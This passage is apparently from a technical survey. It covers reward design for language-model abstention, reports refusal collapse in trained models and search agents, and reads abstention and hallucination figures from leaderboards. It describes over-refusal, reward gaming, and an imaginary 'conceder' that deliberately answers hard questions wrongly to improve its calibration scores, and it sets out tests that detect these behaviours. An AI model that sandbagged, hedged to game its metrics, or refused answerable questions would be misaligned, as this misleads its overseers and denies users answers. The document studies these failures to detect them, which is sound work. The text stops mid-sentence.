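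Stating the threshold in the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, and each prompt gave a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and the matching penalty. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold. At t = 0 it refused too much and often did worse than a model trained the ordinary way, and at t = 1 it still gave wrong answers.

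Since refusing gains nothing at t = 0, the model's refusals there must have carried over from higher thresholds. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from constantly changing thresholds. GRPO may also have contributed, because all responses in a group share a threshold, and normalisation removes much of the difference between small and large penalties.

### Rewards that change with the question

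Several fixes still let the model abstain but make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In Gao and colleagues' version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Abstaining loses 1 if any response in the group is correct and earns 1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a plain correctness reward, which gives 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions, so groups without a correct answer do not favour abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

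| Natural Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), correctness only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
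| Qwen2.5 (7B), KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

The last column is the score under the ternary rule. For Llama, KARL scores higher than the model trained on the ternary reward, so the ternary model was too cautious even under the rule it was trained on. The difference was larger on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where KARL gave 18.7 points more correct answers and only 5.5 points more wrong ones. For Qwen on Natural Questions, the ternary model refused 83% of the questions but scored higher than the more balanced KARL model, because Qwen knew so few of the answers.

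KARL also lowers the effective threshold for answering. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets at least one correct answer in a group of eight attempts 83% of the time, and in those groups abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. The reward therefore often discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Much of KARL's benefit comes from the first stage. When Gao and colleagues skipped it and used only the new reward, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, which is close to the ternary result. When they used only the correctness reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and didn't start again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reinforce.

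*TIAR* keeps the threshold at 0.5 and changes how strongly training reinforces abstentions. After the usual normalisation, it adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. Abstentions gain 0.5 if 25% of attempts are correct and lose 0.8 if 90% are. Putting the same adjustment into the reward worked less well, because on hard questions it raised the group's average, which weakened the signal for the rare correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points compared with the fixed ternary reward.

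The evidence for this repair is thin. The repair improved on the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, by a measure that combines missed and unnecessary abstentions. Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps on 656 questions. Applying the adjustment at 0.3 of its full strength made performance collapse. The method also needs at least one attempted answer to estimate p, so it can't help a model that already refuses every question.

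The collapse was even more extreme in search agents, which look up information over several steps before answering. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 (7B) to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model reached 49.3% accuracy when refusing earned nothing, but when refusing earned 0.05 points, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right.

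The paper describes this as reward hacking, but the model was losing reward. Refusing every question earned about 0.05 per question, while the agent trained without a refusal reward would have earned about 0.49 under the same rule. This was a learning failure, probably because refusing takes one step and a successful search takes many. The model stopped collapsing into constant refusal when it was first taught to search, with 5,000 examples from a stronger model. A refusal reward of 0.2 then led to 23.9% refusals and 48.8% accuracy.

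Their fix estimates the model's chance p of answering each question correctly and sets the basic refusal reward to 1 − p^γ. Choosing γ, which they call the "courage" factor, is in effect another way to choose the threshold for answering. At γ = 1 the model should answer when p is above 0.5, and at γ = 0.2 when p is above about 0.25. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses less often.

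With the taught agent and γ = 0.2, 19.2% of responses were refusals, accuracy was 52.9%, and 66.2% of attempted answers were correct. With a fixed reward of 0.2, accuracy was lower, at 48.8%, and 64.9% of attempted answers were correct. The adjustable reward also prevented the collapse without prior teaching, giving 45.9% accuracy and 24.6% refusals. But it requires testing the model on every training question beforehand, which takes a lot of compute for multi-step searches.

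### Always answering and abstaining later

The remaining fix is to have the model answer every question during training and to apply a confidence threshold only after deployment. Che and colleagues tested a version whose reward gives two points for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score.

Training can correct a bad confidence report because the model still answers and is scored. If the model reports 0 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, the Brier score strongly favours a higher number. This correction works when training adjusts the number directly, but not always when the model writes it as text.

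On the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of easy questions at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its overall accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage. In these runs, a simple predictor estimated confidence from the model's internal activity, so confidence written in words may not work as well.

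The program must apply the threshold only after training. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same reward, as if the program were already withholding those answers during training. The learned confidence stuck at the threshold, ending at 0.7499 for a threshold of 0.75, because the reward below that point did not depend on accuracy.

Wu and colleagues had more success when they had the model state its confidence instead of giving it a threshold in the prompt. They trained it with the threshold-averaged rewards described earlier and applied the threshold to its answers afterwards. To measure selectivity, they compared the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answered everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain on a logarithmic scale was 0.806, against 0.207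 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with itself, so the larger gain doesn't mean the small model is better at mathematics. The small model's calibration also carried over to the factual questions in SimpleQA, where its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was much lower.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models for correctness alone, then fitted a small, separate predictor to the models' internal activity to estimate which answers were right. To compare this fairly with TruthRL, they adjusted the predictor's cut-off until both approaches answered the same share of questions. The predictor's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage over UCPO, another method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training, was 9.4 points.

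The control it offers matters more than its small advantage over TruthRL. A developer can change the coverage of one trained model by moving the cut-off, while TruthRL needs a new training run that may not change coverage much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that TruthRL outperformed a good confidence estimate because it gave better answers. The untrained models picked out wrong answers about as well as TruthRL did when confidence was estimated from agreement among repeated answers.

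### Reconciling the collapse with TruthRL

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the success of TruthRL and *TIAR*. Both methods use a penalty of 1, so replacing it with 1 changes nothing. The collapse also occurs only if answering every question loses points, which may not happen when training data include helpful search results. With search results, the untrained Llama model already got more CRAG questions right than wrong, which fits this explanation.

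Other results from Wei and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Without search results, Qwen2.5 (7B) trained for correctness got 35.3% of CRAG questions right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points. Training with the ternary reward instead produced a selective model that got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong and declined the rest. Its score was well above zero, so it wasn't on the plateau that Che and colleagues describe. Their theory allows such cases, because a model can avoid the collapse if its decision to answer isn't confined to a limited range.

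Che and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models, on short factual questions and with a deliberately hard training mix. They didn't test refusals in ordinary wording, where no single token decides whether the model will answer. Gao and colleagues' models refused in ordinary text and one of them collapsed completely, so collapse isn't limited to models with a two-symbol gate. But Gao and colleagues didn't measure the pull towards the original model, so we don't know whether that pull faded in the same way.

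## Abstention and hedging in released models

Companies rarely publish the rewards they used to train their released models. Outsiders can count how often a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer, but the same counts can have several causes.

### Correct, wrong and declined answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the number of correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, and declined or partial answers count as zero. This is a ternary rule with a penalty of 1, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%.

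The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 80 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

On the early November 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The definitions are enough to work out the remaining counts. If A is the percentage of correct answers and H is the hallucination rate, then

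net score = A − H × (100 − A).

For Gemini 4 Carbon this gives an accuracy of about 59%. The lower half of the table shows both models' scores under other penalties, with their answers unchanged.

| Per 100 questions, rounded | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses nothing | 59 | 68 |
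| Score if it loses 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| Score if it loses 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if it loses 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score if it loses 9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong. The two policies score equally at a penalty of about 0.54 per wrong answer, which corresponds to answering only when confidence is at least 35%. Someone who needs to be more certain than that before acting is better off with Gemini's policy.

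The two models may know about the same amount. Gemini would match Claude's 68 correct answers if it could get a quarter of its 37 unanswered questions right. Even then, it would do better to decline them at a penalty of 1, because a 25% chance is well below the threshold. The leaderboard doesn't show how Gemini would have answered them.

Comparing two Claude models comes closer to holding knowledge constant. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original version of the test, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Per 100 questions, the newer model got 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong, so the two models' net scores were equal. The newer model would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were below 1 and lower if it were above 1.

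Accuracy alone doesn't show these differences. FACTS, a benchmark from Google, includes short factual questions that models must answer without searching the web. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined 13% of these questions and got 64.3% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 55.8%. If it had guessed on the declined questions and been right 20% of the time, its accuracy would have risen by 2.6 points, but its net score with a penalty of 1 per error would have fallen by 7.8. Claude 4.5 Opus had an accuracy of 30.6% on the same questions, but that figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from declining and how much from errors.

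### Companies moving in different directions

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) put Claude 4.1 Opus first because of its low hallucination rate, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because of their higher accuracy. By the time an updated test replaced the original in October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra as the top scorer on the original, with 44.

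Google's models became much less likely to answer wrongly when they didn't have the right answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%.

Some of Anthropic's models moved the other way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 then attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. A model's willingness to answer can evidently change a lot between releases, and models that know more aren't always more cautious.

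Public rankings give developers a reason to care about whether their models decline questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15% in the company's overall index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). A program that declined every question would therefore get 5 index points. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the older leaderboard, at 1%.

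The non-hallucination rate can even cancel the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 started answering one more question in every hundred and always got it right. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 index points. But its 22 wrong answers would now be 22 out of 31 responses that weren't correct, instead of 22 out of 32. The hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, and the index would lose 0.11 points. (The net score doesn't have this fault, since an extra correct answer always adds a full point.)

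The ranking creates this incentive, but there is no evidence that any developer trained a model to exploit it. Models also do not seem to have memorised the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of the updated test differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

### Refusals caused by safety filters

A model can also decline a question it could answer because a safety policy forbids answering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with protections that block some requests about sensitive subjects. Developers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those requests instead.

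The way refusals are scored can greatly change a model's test results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with the older model as a fallback, then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The overall score across all tests barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average can hide heavy refusal in one subject.

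The same arrangement complicates the published counts on AA-Omniscience, because they describe a combination of two models and a filter. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that the older model had answered 9% of the questions put to Claude Fable 5. The September figures imply that Fable 5 declined or partly answered about 12.6% of the questions. If most of the blocked questions had counted as refusals, that share could have been as high as 21.6%, with no change in the model's knowledge or uncertainty.

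In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that benchmarks should keep safety refusals separate from abstention due to low confidence, because mixing them would distort measurements of ability. Partial answers also need their own category, since a response that gives the year of an event but not the day may be neither a refusal nor an error.

### Questions without an answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers, even if the model can't give them. But users may also ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Declining to answer these is correct however capable the model is.

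*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions contained a false premise, lacked essential details or depended on personal opinion. Others concerned unknown facts or events after the model's training. The researchers made some mathematics questions unanswerable by deleting everything but the final sentence of a solvable problem.

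The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. No model did well on every set of questions. Recall was nearly perfect on one set about unknown facts, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing information. On average, size had almost no effect on recall among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The best-known result is that reasoning training lowered abstention by an average of 24%. The average comes from two pairs of models, where one model in each pair had extra training to reason at length before answering. Both reasoning models abstained less than their counterparts, even on mathematics and science. Allowing one of them to reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning text often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

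The two reasoning models learned mainly by imitating worked examples, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of rewarding correct answers. A series of checkpoints from Tülu 3, an open model with published training stages, gives more direct evidence. Its abstention recall fell during reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. An earlier stage of imitation had already caused a sharp drop on questions with missing context, perhaps because its examples rarely included such questions. Both the reward and the choice of examples can therefore make a model decline to answer less often.

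AbstentionBench counts a response as an abstention if it refuses outright, expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. A model that attached a caveat to everything could therefore get a recall of 100%, but if half the questions were unanswerable, its precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate) would be only 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, so the models they tested mostly answered too much rather than hedging too much. The grader, a small language model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which leaves some room for error on individual datasets.

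In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning models miss the flaw in an unanswerable question or notice it and answer anyway. They gave five open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems and told them they could write "I don't know". When a model failed to decline, it either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until it reached the length limit.

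The researchers then interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of cases where a model would otherwise have run out of space, it said "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, with over 80% accuracy for most models by the end of their reasoning.

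Liu and colleagues used this signal to prompt a model to abstain when its internal activity indicated a flawed question.

| Model | Declined unanswerable problems, before → after | Correct on answerable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
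| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5. The models had therefore been answering many questions despite having usable information that something was wrong. This is the opposite of over-abstention, but both show that a model's choice to answer or decline can be a poor measure of what it can detect.

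Ravikumar wrote in September 2026 that training for honesty had since narrowed the gap in deployed models, but offered no new measurements. The higher AA-Omniscience scores do not establish this either, because a model can get better at declining questions about obscure facts and still invent a dog's weight.

### Teaching refusal by example

Concern about over-abstention predates the current rewards. Older methods that taught refusal by imitation, such as R-Tuning, could also make models abstain too often, as with the model that refused most grade-school mathematics problems.

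The labels are part of the difficulty. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 similar questions, and the developer labels each question after a single attempt. About 60 questions will get "I don't know" as the target answer and 40 will get a factual one, although all of them are equally hard. Because the two groups don't really differ, the model may learn to refuse questions in general or to rely on superficial cues in the wording.

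*Alignment for Honesty*, by Yuqing Yang and colleagues (2023), measured the two types of error separately. Its prudence score is the share of unknown questions that a model declines. Its over-conservativeness score is the share of questions answered correctly before training that the model declines afterward. Training made models more prudent, but they also declined some questions they had previously answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training, and afterward declines 30 of the other 40 along with 12 of the 60. Its prudence is then 75% and its over-conservativeness 20%. A count of all 42 refusals would not show how many were useful.

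This method requires the model from before the training, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. They can count a released model's refusals but can't tell which ones replaced a correct answer.

### Responses to a stated penalty

If a question states the penalty for a wrong answer, a tester knows which threshold the model should use. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models this way and found that they answered too often when the penalty was high. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) also found this, and found that models declined too often when the penalty was low.

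Both errors would occur if a model's willingness to answer barely changed with the stated penalty. Suppose a model answers whenever its chance of being right is above 50% and declines otherwise. With a penalty of one ninth of a point, it should answer at any chance above 10%, so declining a question it has a 30% chance of getting right forgoes 0.22 points on average. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only above 90%, so attempting a question it has a 70% chance of getting right loses 2 points on average.

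*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found that models made better decisions when they answered, estimated their confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer, all in separate steps. Part of the difficulty seems to be combining a probability with a set of payoffs, which participants in the urn experiment also struggled to do. Whatever the cause, a model that ignores the stated penalty loses points under the stated rule, so it isn't reward hacking that rule.

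Prompts that don't mention points can also change how often a model declines to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when the model should not give a definite answer. Abstention rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. Two companies could therefore offer the same model with different abstention rates if they gave it different instructions.

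### Costs to users

When a model declines to answer, the user has to look the answer up. Gemini 4 Carbon leaves about 27 more questions per 100 for the user to look up than Claude Fable 5.1 does, which adds about 134 minutes if each lookup takes five minutes. It also gives 17 fewer wrong answers. Declining more often therefore saves time overall if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than about eight minutes, which is likely for a question about a drug dose but much less likely for a pub quiz question.

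Caveats have a less obvious drawback, because the user still gets the answer but may not rely on it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's responses included doubt worded in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and trusted it less. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because fewer of them followed its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

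Expressing doubt helped in this experiment because it made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A caveat on every response could cancel that benefit by making people less likely to accept right answers too. The experiment doesn't show how quickly people would learn to ignore caveats if every response had one.

Few common benchmarks measure the harm from unnecessary caveats. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published by OpenAI, uses criteria written by doctors. Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, which reduces the advantage of adding text to satisfy more criteria. But a short, unnecessary warning can still put someone off useful advice, and a long answer may contain a warning that matters. Measuring the harm would require giving people the same answers with and without the caveats and comparing their decisions.

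### Evidence that would identify the cause

A model may decline many questions because it lacks the knowledge to answer them, a filter blocks the subject, its instructions call for caution, or its training rewarded refusals. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can give the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, but readers can't tell from these figures alone which causes apply.

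A developer could settle much of the question by publishing four things:

- the exact rewards for correct, wrong and declined answers, including any bonus for caution
- results on the same questions from before and after the training stage that used those rewards
- the number of refusals that came from safety filters, and the instructions given to the model during the test
- the share of declined questions that the model gets right when it has to answer

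Suppose Google disclosed that it had trained Gemini 4 Carbon with 1 point for a right answer, a 1-point penalty for a wrong one and no credit for declining, and that the model could have correctly answered 25% of the questions it declined. Answering them would have lost 0.5 points per question on average, so declining would be sensible under that reward. If the model could have answered 70% correctly, answering would have earned 0.4 points per question on average, and the refusals would be a learning failure, assuming that filters and instructions had played no part. But if training had instead given 0.5 points for each refusal, declining those questions would have earned more than answering them, so the reward would explain why the model withheld answers that were usually right.

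## Tests that expose gaming

Ordinary accuracy and calibration scores miss some kinds of gaming and reward others. The four imaginary models described at the start make this easy to check. Each model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones, so any difference in their scores comes from reporting rather than ability.

### Splitting the Brier score

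A poor Brier score can mean that the stated probabilities are wrong, that they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, or that the events are hard to predict. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these causes in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

Put all answers with the same stated confidence p into one group, and let q be the share of that group that is correct. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step, the group's average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). If ȳ is the model's overall accuracy, averaging over all answers gives

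Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy varies between groups, and a higher value is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
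|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Blanket hedger | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Conceder | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2475 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| Over-abstainer (answered only) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The honest model's two groups are 90% and 30% correct. Both are 30 percentage points from its overall accuracy of 60%, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The hedger has only one group, so its resolution is zero. Resolution and AUROC both expose the hedger, but ECE does not because it is zero for all four models.

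The conceder's groups are 90% and 0% correct, each 45 percentage points from its overall 45%, which gives a resolution of 0.45² = 0.2025. Getting every hard question wrong makes its results on them perfectly predictable, which improves its score on both measures. The over-abstainer has no resolution because it answered only easy questions. Low resolution can therefore mean that the questions were alike, rather than that the model hedged.

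Comparing a model with the base-rate forecaster also exposes the hedger but misses the conceder. This forecaster always states the model's overall accuracy, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. The hedger only ties with it, while the conceder beats it by 0.2025, more than twice the honest model's margin.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence had lower resolution than agreement among repeated answers, and the gap remained when the researchers compared both on the same 842 questions. Stated confidence had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), despite a better ECE (0.03 against 0.07). The researchers had recalibrated stated confidence to match each group's accuracy, after which it never rose above 0.5 in nine of ten groups. This fits what the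 forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert say about weather forecasts, that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't add resolution.

Small samples exaggerate resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a split calculated from a finite record is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. Suppose the hedger picked its confidence at random from ten values near 0.6. On 100 questions, chance differences between the ten groups would give it an average resolution of about 0.02, nearly a quarter of the honest model's. On 10,000 questions, the figure would be 0.0002.

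### Accuracy and calibration by difficulty

Counting correct answers exposes the conceder if there is a baseline for comparison. The best baseline is a control, a copy of the same starting model trained on the same questions for correctness alone. If the control performs like the honest model, the conceder matches it on easy questions but gets 0% of the hard ones right, while the control gets 30%. Tan and colleagues found selective conceding this way. Separating the questions by difficulty matters because better results on easy questions can hide losses on hard ones.

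The same grouping makes calibration tests stricter. The hedger's overall ECE is 0, but it states 0.6 confidence on both easy and hard questions, while its accuracy is 90% on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. Its calibration error is 0.3 in each group. Wang, Luo and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find that a model's confidence barely fell on a much harder mathematics test. The conceder passes the stricter test because its hard answers are never right and it says so.

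The difficulty labels must not come from the answers under test. If testers label a question easy because the honest model just got it right, the model's accuracy on "easy" questions is 100% by construction, but its average confidence on them is only 75%, so it looks underconfident. It is safer to base the labels on the control's success rate over separate attempts.

If a model trained with a calibration reward is less accurate than the control, it may be conceding questions it could answer, or the reward may have slowed its learning. To distinguish the two, testers can ask the model for its best guess without asking for a confidence. If accuracy on hard questions returns to the control's level, the model had been holding back answers. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the ability to answer them, or the habit of conceding may have carried over to the new prompt. Testers can also look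 for signs of conceding in the wrong answers, but this doesn't help if the model concedes by giving its second-best guess.

Occasional conceding takes a large test to detect. Testers need roughly 3,500 hard questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 27% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Forcing an answer

The over-abstainer declines 90 questions, 40 of them easy. A forced-answer check with one attempt per question gives only the average accuracy over all 90. At a threshold of 0.75, that average doesn't reveal the easy questions. Repeated attempts give a separate accuracy estimate for each question.

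Testers can use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound to rule out luck. This is the lowest true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. If 18 of 20 attempts are correct, the bound is 0.72, which is enough to show that the true rate exceeds 0.5 but not that it exceeds 0.75. With 230 correct out of 256, about the same proportion, the bound rises to 0.86.

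Che and colleagues applied this bound to the 256 forced answers per question from their collapsed model. In the three runs, 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 easy questions stayed above the answering threshold of 0.82 at every checkpoint they tested.

The same check would almost certainly identify all 40 easy questions that the over-abstainer declined, and none of the hard ones. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering the 40 easy questions would have earned an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points each, or 24 points in total.

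However, repeated attempts can also make sensible caution look excessive. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each of 100 obscure questions, and 30 of those answers are right. The check gives those 30 questions a success rate of 100%, even though the model may have had no way to tell them from the other 70. If it couldn't, declining all 100 would have been correct at a threshold of 0.5. Testers should also average the results over questions that the model has no apparent way to tell apart. On multiple-choice tests, they should also allow for random guesses, which are right 25% of the time with four options.

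Testers who have a model's earlier answers can use those instead. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) did this with 13 models, after adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. The models then declined 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to these questions had an average F1 score of 0.701 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.745 for the questions they still answered. The difference was within statistical noise, so the example made the models more cautious but not clearly more selective.

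Another design, used in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), pairs each multiple-choice question with a near-copy in which a wrong option replaces the correct answer. Both versions include an option to abstain. A model that always abstains does perfectly on the near-copies and fails the originals completely. But abstaining on an original isn't necessarily over-abstention, because the model may not know the answer.

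Pairs also help expose vague wording, if testers count hedged answers separately. *MARO* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. Another never clearly refused, and on unanswerable questions it mostly said that the information was missing and then supplied related facts. This second system looks careful if testers count those responses as abstentions, but reckless if they count them as answers.

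### Risk and coverage

Testers can also rank a model's answers by confidence and measure how the error rate changes as they accept less confident answers. A risk–coverage curve plots risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of all answers that are accepted.

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports such a trade-off for Llama 3.1 (8B). Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, the higher cut-off removed about 7.2 wrong answers and 2.5 right ones. Only 26% of the removed answers were right, so rejecting them makes sense for anyone who requires a higher chance of being right than that.

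The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

| Model | Risk at 10% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.19 |
| Blanket hedger | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Conceder | 10% | 10% | 55% | 0.24 |
| Over-abstainer | 10% | no data | no data | 0.10 (up to 10% coverage) |

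Unlike AUROC, the area ranks the honest model above the conceder, because it includes the extra wrong answers. But an area of 0.24 wouldn't look suspicious without the honest model for comparison. The over-abstainer appears to do best because its curve stops before the hard questions.

A fair score has to count lost coverage against the model. One way is to score every question, including the declined ones. In the next table, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and a program declines for the model whenever the model's stated confidence is below t.

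| Points per 100 questions | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Blanket hedger | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Conceder | 45 | 44 | 40 | 30 |
| Over-abstainer | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The hedger falls behind only at higher thresholds and the conceder only at lower ones, so a test at a single threshold could miss either. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores across a range of thresholds, along with abstention rates for each type of problem. A model scores above zero, the score for refusing every question, exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold.

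Some summaries of a threshold sweep still give the conceder the highest score. On the logarithmic measure of selectivity that Wu and colleagues used, the honest model gains 0.69, the hedger 0 and the conceder 2.40. Wu and colleagues also require accuracy at t = 0 to be at least as high as after ordinary training, and the conceder does not meet that requirement.

Missing data can have the same effect as lost coverage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares two forecasters only on questions that both answered, which removes differences in difficulty. But if one forecaster skipped the hard questions, those questions drop out of the comparison too. Testers should also publish how many questions each forecaster skipped.

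### Changing the stated penalty

Testers can also change the wrong-answer penalty stated in a question. As the penalty rises, the model should decline to answer more often, but its stated confidence should stay the same because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. If its stated confidence falls instead, that would suggest the model is adjusting the confidence it reports to improve its score.

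*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in models that process images and video, uses just two scoring rules. Under the first, a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should answer above 25% confidence. Under the second, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. If the four example models decided by their stated confidence, their coverage would change as follows:

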